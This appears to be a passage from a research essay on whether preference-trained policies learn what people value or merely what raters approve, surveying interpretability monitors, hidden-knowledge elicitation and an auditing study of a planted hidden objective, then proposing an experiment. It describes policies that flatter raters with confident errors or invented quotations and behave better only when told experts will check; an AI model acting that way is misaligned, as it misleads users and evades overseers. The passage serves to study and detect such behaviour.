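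Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team has turned to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

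Research on hidden knowledge has made similar progress. *MechELK* (2026) reports a method that found the relevant knowledge inside a model in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona, which has access to the model's internal states, to report what the model knows. Either method could help to show that a policy knew the capital of Palau when it gave the wrong one, but wouldn't settle whether it did so to please a rater or from a habit of sounding sure.

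In the auditing study, three of four teams worked out the model's hidden objective without knowing how it had been trained. They used sparse autoencoders as well as behavioural tests and searches of the training data. This is encouraging, but researchers had planted the objective and could confirm the teams' answers, whereas nobody has a known answer to check against for an ordinary policy.

### An experiment that would separate the two

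A better test would have real raters compare pairs of answers to factual questions. One group would judge the pairs quickly and without sources. Another would judge the same pairs slowly, with sources, so that researchers could identify the quick group's mistakes. Researchers would then train models of several sizes only on the quick choices, first as reward models and then as policies.

The researchers would also hold back one kind of mistake. For example, the training data could include pairs in which a confident tone misled the raters, but none in which an invented quotation did, even though the same raters fall for both. Finally, they would tell the trained policy that experts with sources were going to grade its answers. The possible outcomes differ:

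| What the policy has learned to aim at | Confident errors | Invented quotations | Told that experts will check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people value in an answer | Avoids them | Avoids them | Little change |
| Nothing beyond a habit of sounding sure | Makes them | No more than before training | Little change |
| What raters approve | Makes them | Makes them | Avoids both |

The results might be mixed, since a network can use several concepts at once. Repeating the experiment with more data would show whether accuracy on the misleading pairs rises and then falls, as it did in the reward-modelling test. Researchers would also have to test each model before preference training, because it might already be biased toward quotations.

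None of the studies above combines these steps. Burns and colleagues used small models as supervisors and did not train a policy against the resulting reward models. They list human supervisors, different kinds of label bias and the effect of reinforcement learning as open questions. Mallen and colleagues marked the errors with a name, and Wen and colleagues had no standard of helpfulness independent of raters and reward models. The auditing study tested biases that the model had not been trained to exploit, but only after teaching the model about them.

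The proposed test works for accuracy because researchers can check quick choices against sources to see whether they were wrong. For length or courtesy, the only standard available would be the slow group's choices, and using it would assume that people's slower choices are closer to what they value.
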